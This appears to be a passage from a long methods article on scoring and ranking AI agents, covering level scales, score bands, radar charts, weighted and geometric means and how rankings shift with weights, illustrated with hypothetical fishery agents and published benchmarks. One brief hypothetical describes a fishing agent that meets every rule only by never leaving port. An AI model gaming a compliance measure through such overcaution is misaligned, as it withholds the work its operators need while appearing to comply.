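The levels are easy to understand, but they don't solve every problem of scale. Li and colleagues warn that levels are comparable only within a game, so level 3 in Gomoku may not reflect the same skill as level 3 in Reversi. The platform had too few strong poker programs, so Gemini reached the top of the scale. In chess, the gaps between levels were so large that four of the five leading models got the same score, level 1 with no progress.

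The steps within a game aren't equal either. On the Elo scale used in chess, winning 70% of games corresponds to a rating gap of about 147 points, and winning 90% to about 382. One step could therefore be more than twice as large as another.

An evaluator could use the same approach for consequence prediction. Suppose a simple forecaster that always repeats last season's catch misses by 6 tonnes on average, and a program that knows the other fleet's strategy misses by 1 tonne because of luck. If the simple forecaster scores 0 and the program scores 1, an agent that misses by 2 tonnes scores (6 − 2) / (6 − 1) = 0.8, which means it has closed four fifths of the gap between the simple forecast and the best available one.

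### Five bands for every measure

Another approach is to sort every score into a few named bands. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight qualities, including capability, safety and human oversight. It uses different cut-offs for different kinds of metric. The table shows the cut-offs for rates.

| Band | Meaning | If higher is better | If lower is better |
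|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent | 0.80 or more | Under 0.05 |
| 3 | Good | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 2 | Adequate | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 1 | Below expectations | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0 | Unacceptable | Under 0.20 | 0.40 or more |

The stricter cut-offs in the last column make sense for faults, because an agent that does something harmful 20% of the time should not be rated excellent. But they can make an agent's band depend on how the evaluator words the measure. Agent R keeps the rules 60% of the time, which is "good" in the first column of cut-offs, but the same behavior expressed as a 40% violation rate is "unacceptable" in the second. Raza and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assigning each of their own metrics to one set of cut-offs. An evaluator who adds a compliance measure has to choose between scoring compliance and scoring violations, and the violation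 rate seems the better choice when violations do real harm.

The framework instead sets a target range for refusals and requests for help, because too many can be as bad as too few. The default target for abstaining is 10–30% of cases. A similar range could identify a fishing agent that follows every rule only because it stays in port.

Bands discard information, since 0.60 and 0.79 get the same label but 0.80 gets a different one. Bands for win rates and Elo ratings also still depend on the other systems in the test. The framework gives band 4 to the top quarter of the pool and band 1 to the bottom quarter (or band 0 to systems below a set floor), so a system can change bands when others join. The cut-offs are defaults chosen by the framework's designers, who call testing them in practice an essential next step.

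### Inferring abilities from what a task demands

None of these scales fully accounts for question difficulty. Measurement layouts, which Smith and colleagues used to analyze the Concordia contest, try to do so by estimating an agent's capabilities from its scores and each task's demands. They extend the single-capability formula in the previous section to several capabilities.

Before the contest, the designers tagged the scenarios with the skills they expected agents to need, such as persuasion, negotiation or calculation. A statistical model then estimated the abilities that best explained each agent's scores. If an agent does well when a scenario needs only calculation but badly when it also needs persuasion, the model gives it a low estimate for persuasion. The output is a profile of these estimates, each with a range of uncertainty.

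In these profiles, the top agents differed from the rational-agent baseline mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. If these findings are right, they are much more useful to a developer than a score of 0.426.

To test the measurement layouts, Smith and colleagues estimated abilities from some of the data and predicted scores in the rest. The layouts predicted about as well as linear regression, a much simpler method, and worse than XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For some agents, all three methods did worse than predicting the agent's average score every time. The published profiles cover only the agents whose scores the layouts predicted reasonably well.

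The tags are also hard to separate from the environments. Four of the five environments, all except haggling, carry the persuasion tag, so an agent that was unusually good at haggling could look weak at persuasion. Only one environment, in which friends try to agree on a pub, carries the coordination tag, so "coordination ability" may just be skill at that environment. The researchers also dropped any tag that went with higher scores, because they wanted every tag to mark a difficulty. To use this method on the four measures, an evaluator should design tasks whose demands vary independently, for example by setting easy and hard forecasts under both simple and complicated rules.

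### A chart built on observed limits

Evaluators often draw a capability profile as a radar chart, which plots each measure on its own spoke and joins the points into a polygon. The polygon's shape depends on the scale the evaluator chose, and a reader who sees only the polygon may not notice that choice.

In *SciCore-Mol*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) used radar charts to compare their chemistry model with six others, including GPT-5. Each chart has five spokes, such as general knowledge and planning chemical syntheses. Each spoke shows an average of results that the researchers scaled so that the worst observed result became 0 and the best became 100. The seven models' accuracy on organic chemistry questions ranged only from 64.36% to 72.93%, but scaling those results this way gives Qwen3-8B 0 and GPT-5 100. Accuracy at predicting the product of a reaction ranged from 22% to 93.66%, and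 that much larger gap also becomes 100 points.

If the organic chemistry scale instead ran from 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, to 100%, Qwen3-8B would get 52 and GPT-5 would get 64. Those scores would correctly show that both models know a fair amount but neither is close to perfect.

Measures where lower is better also have to be inverted, which can be done in more than one way. The paper says it inverts them before scaling but doesn't specify how. In predicting how well substances dissolve in water, GPT-5 had the largest error (17.76), SciCore-Mol had the smallest (1.73), and GPT-4o's was 5.94. GPT-4o scores 74 out of 100 if inverting means putting a minus sign in front of the errors, but 21 if it means dividing 1 by them.

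Chen and colleagues conclude from the charts that SciCore-Mol has the most balanced profile. It may well be balanced, but the charts are weak evidence of that. Their axis limits come from the observed scores, so the shape of each polygon depends on which other models took the tests. On a chart drawn this way, Q would look like the least balanced of the three fishery agents.

### What the area measures

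Readers naturally take a bigger polygon to mean a better agent. On a four-spoke chart, each pair of neighboring scores forms a right-angled triangle with the center, and the triangle's area is half the product of the two scores. Adding the four triangles gives

area = ½(*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₂*s*₃ + *s*₃*s*₄ + *s*₄*s*₁) = ½(*s*₁ + *s*₃)(*s*₂ + *s*₄)

The area formula multiplies the scores on neighboring spokes, so the order of the spokes affects the area. An agent with scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 gets an area of 0.72 if its two high scores are next to each other, but only 0.40 if they are opposite. An agent that scores 0.5 on everything gets 0.50 in any order. The order of the spokes therefore determines which agent looks better. Feldman rejects such comparisons for this reason in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*.

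*Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety in multiple outcome network meta-analysis* explains that *J* measures can be placed around a radar chart in (*J* − 1)!/2 different orders. Orders that differ only by rotation or direction count as one because they give the same area. Four measures have three orders, and eight have 2,520. MAgIC, where models with bigger polygons won more games, has seven scores and therefore 360 possible orders.

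The area of a radar chart's polygon also exaggerates differences between agents. Doubling every score quadruples the area, so an agent that scores 0.8 on every measure has a polygon four times as large as one that scores 0.4.

The area also depends on how even an agent's scores are. P and Q have the same mean, but Q's polygon has a larger area in all three axis orders (1.19 against 1.14 in the order used in the tables above). With observed limits, P's area is larger, at 0.58 against Q's 0.20. If the evaluator then puts logical consistency opposite factual correctness, the two axes on which Q has zeros, Q's polygon becomes a straight line with no area.

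A spie chart gives each measure its own slice, like a pie chart with slices of different lengths, so the order of the measures doesn't change the total area as it does in a radar chart. The chart still exaggerates differences if the length of a slice is the score, because the area of a slice grows with the square of its length.

### How well people read radar charts

Experiments suggest that many people find radar charts difficult. *Making sense of PROM outcomes* (Limmen, van Muilekom and colleagues, 2026) tested 558 children aged 8 to 18 in the Netherlands on charts of patients' answers to health questionnaires. Some charts showed five areas of life, such as sleep and friendships, and the children had to say whether the patient had improved or got worse between two dates.

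| Chart | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Clarity rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 79% | 15% | 6% | 7.9 |
| Balloon | 61% | 22% | 18% | 6.8 |
| Line | 58% | 24% | 18% | 6.8 |
| Radar | 41% | 23% | 37% | 5.3 |

Much of the radar chart's poor result came from children who gave up. Among those who chose an answer, 64% were right with the radar chart and 84% with bars. The comparison somewhat favored the bars, because every child had already answered questions about simpler bar and line charts. But practice can't fully explain the gap, because the children had also practiced with line charts and still did much worse with them than with bars.

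Round layouts may be harder to read even without a polygon. *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance* (2022) compared bar charts on straight axes with bars arranged in a circle. All three groups of readers were 7.5% to 13.7% less accurate with the circular version and took 5 to 6 seconds longer to answer. These weren't radar charts, so the result is only indirect evidence.

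One experiment favored the radar chart. *A New Way to Look at the Data* showed 54 high school students how British and Polish people had rated ten values, such as security. The two nations' answers overlapped by 88% on average. Students who saw a radar chart rated the nations' values 70 out of 100 for similarity, while those who saw ten bar charts rated them 31. But the bar charts had shortened axes, which magnified small differences. In a separate experiment with 251 adults, people saw much more similarity in bar charts with full axes than in bar charts with shortened ones. The choice of axis limits may therefore explain much of the radar chart's advantage. Observed limits magnify differences in the same way on any chart.

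None of these experiments used scores for AI agents or compared radar charts with tables. A table of three agents and four measures has only 12 numbers, and it seems the safest choice for anyone who has to make a decision.

### Drawing one honestly

Radar charts show a whole profile in one compact shape, so a reader can see at once that P's polygon has a dent at consequence prediction. *Radar Charts*, guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency, recommends them for showing strengths and weaknesses on a common scale. *Multidimensional mechanics*, which used them to compare 15 biological materials, argues that they help reveal trade-offs and similar profiles.

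That study also proposes arranging the spokes to make the total area as large as possible, which puts related properties side by side. This gives a reason for the order, but the order then depends on the results, and adding a new agent could change it. An evaluator who compares agents over time should use the same order on every chart and choose it in advance. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, which also favors radar charts, acknowledges that some orders are natural and others arbitrary. The four measures have no natural order, so the evaluator should tell readers to compare the lengths of the spokes and ignore the area.

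Each spoke needs its lower and upper limits printed on it, with a note on where they came from. Marking reference points, such as the score of a random player or a naive forecaster, also helps.

A radar chart with several agents soon becomes unreadable because their polygons overlap. Nightingale's *The stellar chart*, an article in a data-visualization magazine, suggests small charts side by side, with the categories in the same places and the same minimum and maximum on each. Significance's *Off the radar* points out that readers may focus on the contrast between opposite categories when a round chart has an even number of them. Even on separate four-spoke charts, a reader might therefore see compliance and factual correctness as a trade-off just because they face each other.

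The chart should also show uncertainty, which can differ greatly between spokes. If P's compliance score of 0.98 comes from 1,000 turns, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.97 to 0.99. If P's prediction score of 0.35 comes from 20 yes-or-no forecasts, the interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.57. A thin outline makes both scores look equally precise. The evaluator can draw the interval as a bar along each spoke, or print the number of turns or forecasts beside it.

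A missing score shouldn't look like a zero, so Raza and colleagues mark unmeasured qualities as "not applicable". If a radar chart with four spokes skips a missing score and joins the points on either side, the line runs through the center because those points lie on opposite spokes. The polygon is then identical to that of an agent that scored 0. The evaluator should leave the outline open at the missing spoke and label it "not measured".

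## Weights and total scores

Someone who has to choose one of the three fishery agents may want a single number for each. A total score is one number computed from several measures, and the commonest kind is the weighted mean:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄

Here *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the agent's scores on the four measures, and the weights *w* add up to 1. In this formula, the weights determine how much an agent has to gain on one measure to make up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.10 on consequence prediction makes up for a loss of 0.10 on compliance. If compliance has a weight of 1/2 and the other measures have 1/6 each, the gain has to be 0.30. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, warns that many users confuse this meaning of a weight with the importance of a measure.

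An evaluator who is unsure about a weight can ask how much better an agent's forecasts would have to be to make up for ten more illegal catches in every hundred seasons. If no improvement would be enough, a weighted mean is the wrong formula for any choice of weights.

### How much a measure really counts

A measure's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the agents differ on it. Suppose their compliance scores range from 0.97 to 0.99 and their prediction scores from 0.35 to 0.79. Compliance, with a weight of 1/2, can then add at most 0.01 to the gap between two agents' total scores, while prediction can add about 0.07 with a weight of only 1/6.

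*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven models on running a simulated online clothes shop. The total score is 70% business (growth in the shop's net assets), 20% reliability (orders shipped on time and returns handled) and 10% continuity (the share of working periods the agent attended). Every model scored 1.000 for continuity, so that measure added 0.1 to every total and did not affect the ranking. Continuity can still matter for weaker agents. In a separate test with a different harness, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.521 for continuity before any training on the task.

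Correlation between measures also affects the total score, because whatever two near-duplicate measures share gets both weights. Logical consistency and factual correctness correlate at 0.998 among P, Q and R, so equal weights give half of the total weight to two measures that are almost the same for these three agents.

A measure that conflicts with the others can even end up working backwards. Compliance has a quarter of the weight in the plain mean of P, Q and R, yet it correlates with that mean at −0.80, because the agent with the best mean is the worst at keeping the rules. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, prove a limit on what weights can do about such conflicts. If two scores correlate at *r*, no positively weighted sum of the two can have a correlation above

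√((1 + *r*) / 2)

with both of them. Compliance and consequence prediction correlate at −0.88 among the three agents, so the limit is about 0.24. Any total of those two scores will be a poor guide to at least one of them.

### Five ways to combine scores

With a weighted mean, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on any other, at the same rate however low that score is. Other rules for combining scores treat this trade-off differently.

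The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

total = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × *s*₃^*w*₃ × *s*₄^*w*₄

The geometric mean responds to percentage changes in scores, so a small increase in a low score raises the total more than the same increase in a high one if the weights are equal. With equal weights, P could gain 0.01 on prediction, where it scores 0.35, and lose nearly 0.03 on compliance, where it scores 0.98, without changing its total. An agent that scores 0 on any measure gets a total of 0.

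With the minimum, the agent's total is its lowest score. This assumes that nothing can offset the worst weakness, and improving any other score does not raise the total.

A pass mark removes every agent that scores below a set level on some measure, and another rule then ranks the rest. This assumes there is a level below which an agent is unusable. It also treats scores of 0.69 and 0.70 as very different if the pass mark lies between them.

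A Pareto comparison ranks one agent above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It needs no weights, but it often leaves two agents unranked.

| Rule | P | Q | R | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | R |
| Weighted mean, half the weight on compliance | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | P |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | R |
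| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Q |
| Compliance pass mark of 0.70, then plain mean | 0.77 | 0.77 | Removed | P and Q tie |
| Pareto comparison | Unbeaten | Unbeaten | Unbeaten | None |

Each of the original agents comes first under some reasonable rule. R scores higher than P under the plain mean, which gives each measure 25% of the weight, but P overtakes R once compliance has about 31% and the other three measures share the rest equally. The Pareto comparison is still useful because it lets an evaluator drop agent S, added in the previous section, without choosing any weights. S scores lower than P on all four measures.

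The choice between a weighted mean and a pass mark can change the verdict on an agent. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested nine models on investment-banking tasks. Experienced bankers wrote a rubric for each task, with about 150 yes/no checks on average, and gave each check a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed just over half of the checks, but it passed every check with a weight of 10 on only 2% of the tasks.

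Bankers had reviewed the critical checks to make sure that failing any one of them would make the work unacceptable to show a client. Under the weighted mean, however, passing ten checks of weight 1 makes up for failing a critical one. The weighted mean is still useful for comparing models, because almost none of them reach the pass mark. The pass mark is the better guide for deciding whether to send the work to a client.

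### A sliding scale between the mean and the minimum

The plain mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family. For *n* scores,

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the plain mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of *p* give low scores more weight. R scores higher than Q down to *p* = −1 (0.775 to 0.770), but Q scores higher at *p* = −2.

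*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied this family of means to GPT-5's scores on ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory. The plain mean was 58% and the geometric mean was 16%. To avoid relying on one value of *p*, the paper averaged the results for all values from −1 to 1, which gave 24%.

Most of that drop comes from a single score. GPT-5 got 0 for storing long-term memories, which would have made its geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth. If the replacement had been one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been about 40% instead of 16%. Both replacements are arbitrary, and the resulting difference in the mean is larger than many differences between models. Averaging over *p* doesn't remove the choice of rule, because someone still has to choose the range of *p*.

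### DSGBench: five measures from six games

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a weighted mean to score six models from 2024 or earlier on strategic games. The games were StarCraft II (a real-time war game), Civilization (building an empire in turns), Street Fighter III (a fighting game), Diplomacy, Werewolf and Stratego (capturing a flag hidden among disguised pieces). Models played ten matches per scenario against either the game's built-in opponents or GPT-4o-mini.

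Each of the five measures draws on several games:

| Measure | Games | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Diplomacy, Stratego | 25% |
| Real-time decision-making | StarCraft II, Street Fighter III | 20% |
| Social reasoning | Diplomacy, Werewolf | 20% |
| Team collaboration | Diplomacy, Werewolf | 15% |
| Adaptive learning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III, Stratego | 20% |

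Within each game, the measures use detailed statistics. In StarCraft II, for example, strategic planning covers how fast the model gathers resources, how much of them it spends, how fully it uses its capacity for units and how many technologies it researches. The formula for the total is

*S* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ *β*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*R̄*ⱼ − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ)

*R̄*ⱼ is the model's average result on statistic *j*, min-max scaled using theoretical limits so that all statistics share a common scale. The weights *w*ⱼ combine the statistics into a measure, and the weights *W*ᵢ combine the measures into a total. The adjustment factor *β*ᵢ, which is above 0 and at most 1, accounts for how strongly a scenario emphasizes a measure.

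The weights in the table were inferred from the six published totals, and they reproduce all six. They add up to 1, so the adjustment factors changed nothing here. The *W*ᵢ must add up to 1 before adjustment, and any factor below 1 would have made the combined weights add up to less.

| Model | Planning | Real-time | Social | Team | Adaptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.88 | 48.45 | 60.17 | 22.46 | 64.23 | 56.16 |
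| GPT-4o | 54.59 | 40.47 | 83.27 | 34.31 | 52.79 | 54.10 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.92 | 46.97 | 68.23 | 26.85 | 68.50 | 53.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.94 | 52.32 | 74.25 | 26.18 | 47.68 | 47.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.47 | 66.35 | 40.78 | 26.33 | 34.35 | 45.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 36.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.72 | 10.94 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o have similar totals but different strengths. Gemini leads by 18 points on planning, and GPT-4o leads by 23 on social reasoning. Gemini's plain mean across the five measures is 53.6, and GPT-4o's is 53.1. If social reasoning counts twice, GPT-4o comes first with 58.1, DeepSeek-V2.5 is second with 55.1, and Gemini drops to third with 54.7. GPT-4o is probably the best choice of these six for a negotiation agent, although it isn't first in the published ranking.

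The top three totals are also too close to rank with much confidence. They span 2.4 points, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.7. DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model, trails GPT-4o by only 0.35 points, although Tang and colleagues describe the open models' totals as significantly lower than those of the leading closed models.

Planning affects the total score more than team collaboration does, and the difference is larger than their weights suggest. Planning's weight is 1.7 times that of team collaboration, but among the top five models, planning scores also vary more, differing by up to 40 points, compared with up to 12 for team collaboration. After weighting, planning can change the total by up to 10 points and team collaboration by less than 2.

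Llama 3.1 8B's zeros in planning, social reasoning and teamwork are mainly evidence of poor compliance. According to Tang and colleagues, the model couldn't follow the instructions and produce valid actions, which led to zeros in some scenarios. They list no running time for it in StarCraft II or Civilization, so it apparently never played a usable match of either. It did score on real-time decisions, where it was only 3.5 points behind GPT-4o.

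DSGBench has no separate measure of compliance to record this problem. The closest is the share of attempted actions that succeed, which counts towards the adaptive learning score along with the win rate. Neither measures learning itself, since a model that won every match from the start would score well without adapting. A clearer report would give Llama 3.1 8B a very low compliance score and mark the three abilities as "not measured".

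### Why some rankings survive new weights

Sha and Zhao tested how much weights matter on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 open models by their average score on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. None of the tests involves an opponent. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every set equally likely. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models reached first place. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics test.

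The leader changed in 12% of trials when the random weights stayed fairly close to equal, and in 63% when most of the weight tended to fall on one or two tests.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that the ranking in their simulated shop was much more stable. They recalculated the totals with more weight on reliability (50% business, 40% reliability, 10% continuity) and then with business alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places both times. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in fifth and sixth place, swapped when reliability had more weight.

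| Model | Business | Reliability | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

Three sets of weights are a much weaker test than 10,000, but the component scores show that more trials would have made no difference. New weights can reverse the order of two models only if each scores higher than the other on at least one component. Each of the top four models scores higher than every model below it on both business and reliability, and all models have the same continuity score, so no weights could change the top four as long as business or reliability has some weight. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol can swap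 places, because they are the only two models that each outscore the other on a component.

The weights affect one of the paper's main comparisons, between models and people. Human experts scored 0.708 in total, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.700. They were more reliable (0.944) but did slightly worse at business (0.599), so DeepSeek scores higher if only business counts. It also reached the pass mark more often, 49% of the time compared with the experts' 39%. The human lead also depends on which attempts are counted. Three of the 33 human results replaced earlier completed attempts, and with the earliest attempts the human average is 0.656.

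On the Open LLM Leaderboard, thousands of models compete and they often have opposite strengths, so many more can reach first place under some set of weights. This is true even though the six tests overlap heavily. Sha and Zhao estimate that they behave like about 1.7 independent measures, and the BBH reasoning test and the MMLU-Pro knowledge test correlate at 0.96. As with Hardy and colleagues' rankings, high correlations across thousands of models don't determine the order of the best few. RQEval's rankings hardly changed under seven sets of weights, but they included only seven models.

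Changing which tests count toward the total can matter as much as changing their weights. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, which BBH nearly duplicates, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. They conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the weights do. They may be right, but the two effects are hard to compare because they measured the effect of weights by changes of leader and the effect of test choice by correlations between whole rankings.

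### Choosing the weights

Evaluators usually weight measures equally because it is simple and makes it hard to adjust the weights to favor a particular agent. But the OECD points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and its effect depends on how the evaluator divides up the measures. Suppose the fishery evaluator splits compliance into two measures, one for output format and one for catch limits. Compliance now makes up two fifths of the total instead of a quarter. If each agent keeps its old compliance score on both new measures, P overtakes R, although neither agent has changed.

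Expert weights make the value judgement explicit. In one method that the OECD describes, each expert divides a fixed budget of points among the measures. It works for up to 10 or 12 measures, beyond which the task becomes too taxing. The difficulty is that experts may want different things. Suppose a fisheries regulator and a fleet owner each have 100 points:

| | Compliance | Logical consistency | Factual correctness | Consequence prediction | Ranking |
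|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | P, Q, R |
| Owner | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 | Q, R, P |
| Average of the two | 40 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35 | Q, R, P |

The averaged weights produce the same ranking as the owner's, though R and P are almost tied, at 0.734 and 0.733. A reader who sees only the averaged weights wouldn't know that the regulator preferred P. When experts disagree this much, it is better to publish a separate total for each expert.

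The OECD notes that data-derived weights, such as those from principal component analysis, correct for overlap between measures and don't reflect their importance. They can be a very poor guide to quality, even though they seem more objective. For P, Q and R, the first component gives positive weights to logical consistency and factual correctness but a negative weight to consequence prediction, so a better forecaster would get a lower total. Three agents are far too few for this analysis, but with any number of agents the method would not take into account that good forecasts are desirable.

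The results also depend on the statistical technique. In the OECD's example, an index of countries' technological achievement, the weight for university education is 16% with principal components and 2% with maximum likelihood, another standard method.

A different data-based approach, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that suit it best. Applied to the fishery, it would be fair to every agent but wouldn't help in choosing one, because all three would tie for first. P wins if only compliance counts, Q wins if only compliance and prediction count, with equal weight, and R wins if everything counts equally.

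Weights chosen for a specific use are the easiest to justify, because someone can explain them. A regulator can say how much harm an illegal catch does, and an owner can say how much harm a bad forecast does. But the total is valid only for that use, and a developer whose agent did badly could look for a use whose weights would put that agent first. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the weights before they see any scores.

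### Testing the weights

The OECD recommends that evaluators test any choice of weights by recalculating the ranking with other plausible weights, with other ways of combining and scaling the scores, and with some measures left out. Evaluators can then publish a range of ranks for each agent instead of a single rank.

Under Sha and Zhao's random weights, R ranks first in the fishery in 50% of cases, P in 36% and Q in 14%. R's lead under equal weights is therefore less secure than that of the Open LLM Leaderboard's top model, which kept first place in 62% of trials.

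These percentages are calculated as if every set of weights were equally reasonable, including sets that ignore compliance almost entirely, which no regulator would accept. They therefore aren't the chances that each agent is the best choice. The percentages are more informative if the intended users give the lowest and highest weight they would accept on each measure, and the random weights are drawn from within those limits.

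## Whether a total score hides how an agent fails

The fishery agents P and Q both average 0.77 across the four measures, although P keeps the rules far better than Q and forecasts far worse. The usual argument for publishing separate scores starts from cases like this one and needs four premises:

1. Agents with different profiles can have the same total.
2. Real agents differ in this way.
3. The differences matter for someone's decision.
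4. Separate scores reveal the differences.

The first premise follows from arithmetic alone, but the others need evidence, and any of them could be false. The second would be false, for example, if a single general ability determined every score.

### How much a total can hide

If four scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of *m*, none can be below 4*m* − 3, because the other three are at most 1. With a mean of 0.77, the compliance score could therefore be as low as 0.08. With a mean of 0.95, no score can be below 0.80, and with a mean of 0.99, none can be below 0.96. A plain mean can therefore hide much more about a middling agent than about an excellent one, though most owners would still worry about an agent that breaks one rule in five.

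A score on a single measure is usually also an average over many questions or turns, and it can hide differences in the same way. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* by asking language models the same question in several wordings. They call the share of wordings that a model answers correctly the question's accessibility, *a*. Suppose model A answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while model B answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Each model then gets five attempts at each question, in five randomly chosen wordings.

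| Model | Average | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The last two columns are the averages, over all questions, of 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵ and *a*⁵. Faghih and colleagues prove a more general result for two models with the same average. For each model, they plot the share of questions that reach each level of accessibility. If the curves cross exactly once, one model is at least as good as the other whenever every attempt must succeed, and no better whenever one success is enough.

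### Whether real models differ

Faghih and colleagues tested about 20 models on each of six sets of tasks, such as school mathematics and calling software tools. They found 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, one model did better when one success in five attempts was enough, and the other did better when all five had to succeed.

Such a reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. With two attempts, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes always add up to 2*a*, where *a* is the average success rate. So if two models have the same average, the one that leads on one figure trails by the same amount on the other. The link is looser with five attempts, but one should still expect reversals among near-tied models.

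Both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and in eight of those the difference was statistically clear in both directions. The most extreme pair was Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 led by 10.0 points when all five answers had to be right and trailed by 9.3 when one right answer was enough. Real models with nearly the same average can therefore differ considerably under these two scoring rules, although most near-tied pairs differ only slightly.

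Paquin and Jain (2026) argue in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that MMLU's total mainly tracks how well a model retrieves facts. They analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models and split the test into 19 STEM subjects, which they expect to need more reasoning, and 38 others, which they expect to need more recall. They accept that the split is rough, since college biology needs plenty of recall and formal logic isn't on the STEM side. Of the 50 models with the best totals, 46 were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 39 were on the STEM questions. Someone who used the total to choose models for scientific work would therefore get about 22% of the choices wrong.

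Paquin and Jain's own checks weaken this conclusion considerably. Non-STEM questions make up 78% of the test, so the total was bound to follow them more closely. When they replaced the STEM questions with a random set of the same size, 14% of the top 50 changed, and when they used a random group of whole subjects, 22% changed, the same as for STEM. They also estimate that ability on the STEM and non-STEM questions correlates at 0.965. A small asymmetry remained when they compared equal numbers of questions, but the results give little reason to think that the total measures recall in particular.

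About 84% of the models ranked almost equally high on both parts, but a minority, including Qwen2-72B, did much better on STEM. These tended to be models tuned for reasoning. A total like this describes most models well, but a reader can't tell from it whether a particular model is one of the exceptions it describes badly.

Neither study involves an opponent, but there is some evidence from games. For example, the two leading models in DSGBench had similar total scores, but one was far ahead on planning and the other on social reasoning.

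### What an average over time removes

Averages over a whole game can also hide changes during it. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students in four crisis simulations, about the Arctic, the Middle East, US-China tensions and an American wildfire. Each group of students represented a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu in each round. The models got the same briefings and menus. The table shows how often four of the models chose the same action as the students.

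| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% | 45% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% | 30% |

Mistral and Qwen look similar in the last column, but Mistral's agreement with the students fell by two thirds while Qwen's hardly changed. Mistral and ChatGPT were one decision apart in the first round and eight apart in the second. An average over the whole crisis would also hide that all six models chose more severe actions in the second round.

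Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start from similar rules of thumb and then update their strategies differently. Another possible explanation is that the wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised overall agreement in the first round but not the second. If the 18 extra first-round decisions came from that simulation, and Gemini matched the students on all of them, Gemini's agreement on the other three crises would have fallen only from 36% to 33%. Mistral's would still have fallen from 27% to 16%, so the same assumption can't explain its drop.

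The other explanation is that the models had less information. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but the published prompt asks a model for both rounds in a single answer. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent adapts should show it what happened and then score each round separately. (Agreement with students isn't a measure of quality either, since the students may have chosen badly.)

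### When the difference matters

A difference between two agents matters only if somebody would act on it. If one agent is better on every measure, nobody needs a profile to choose between them. In the simulated clothes shop, for example, the top four models were better on every measure than those below them.

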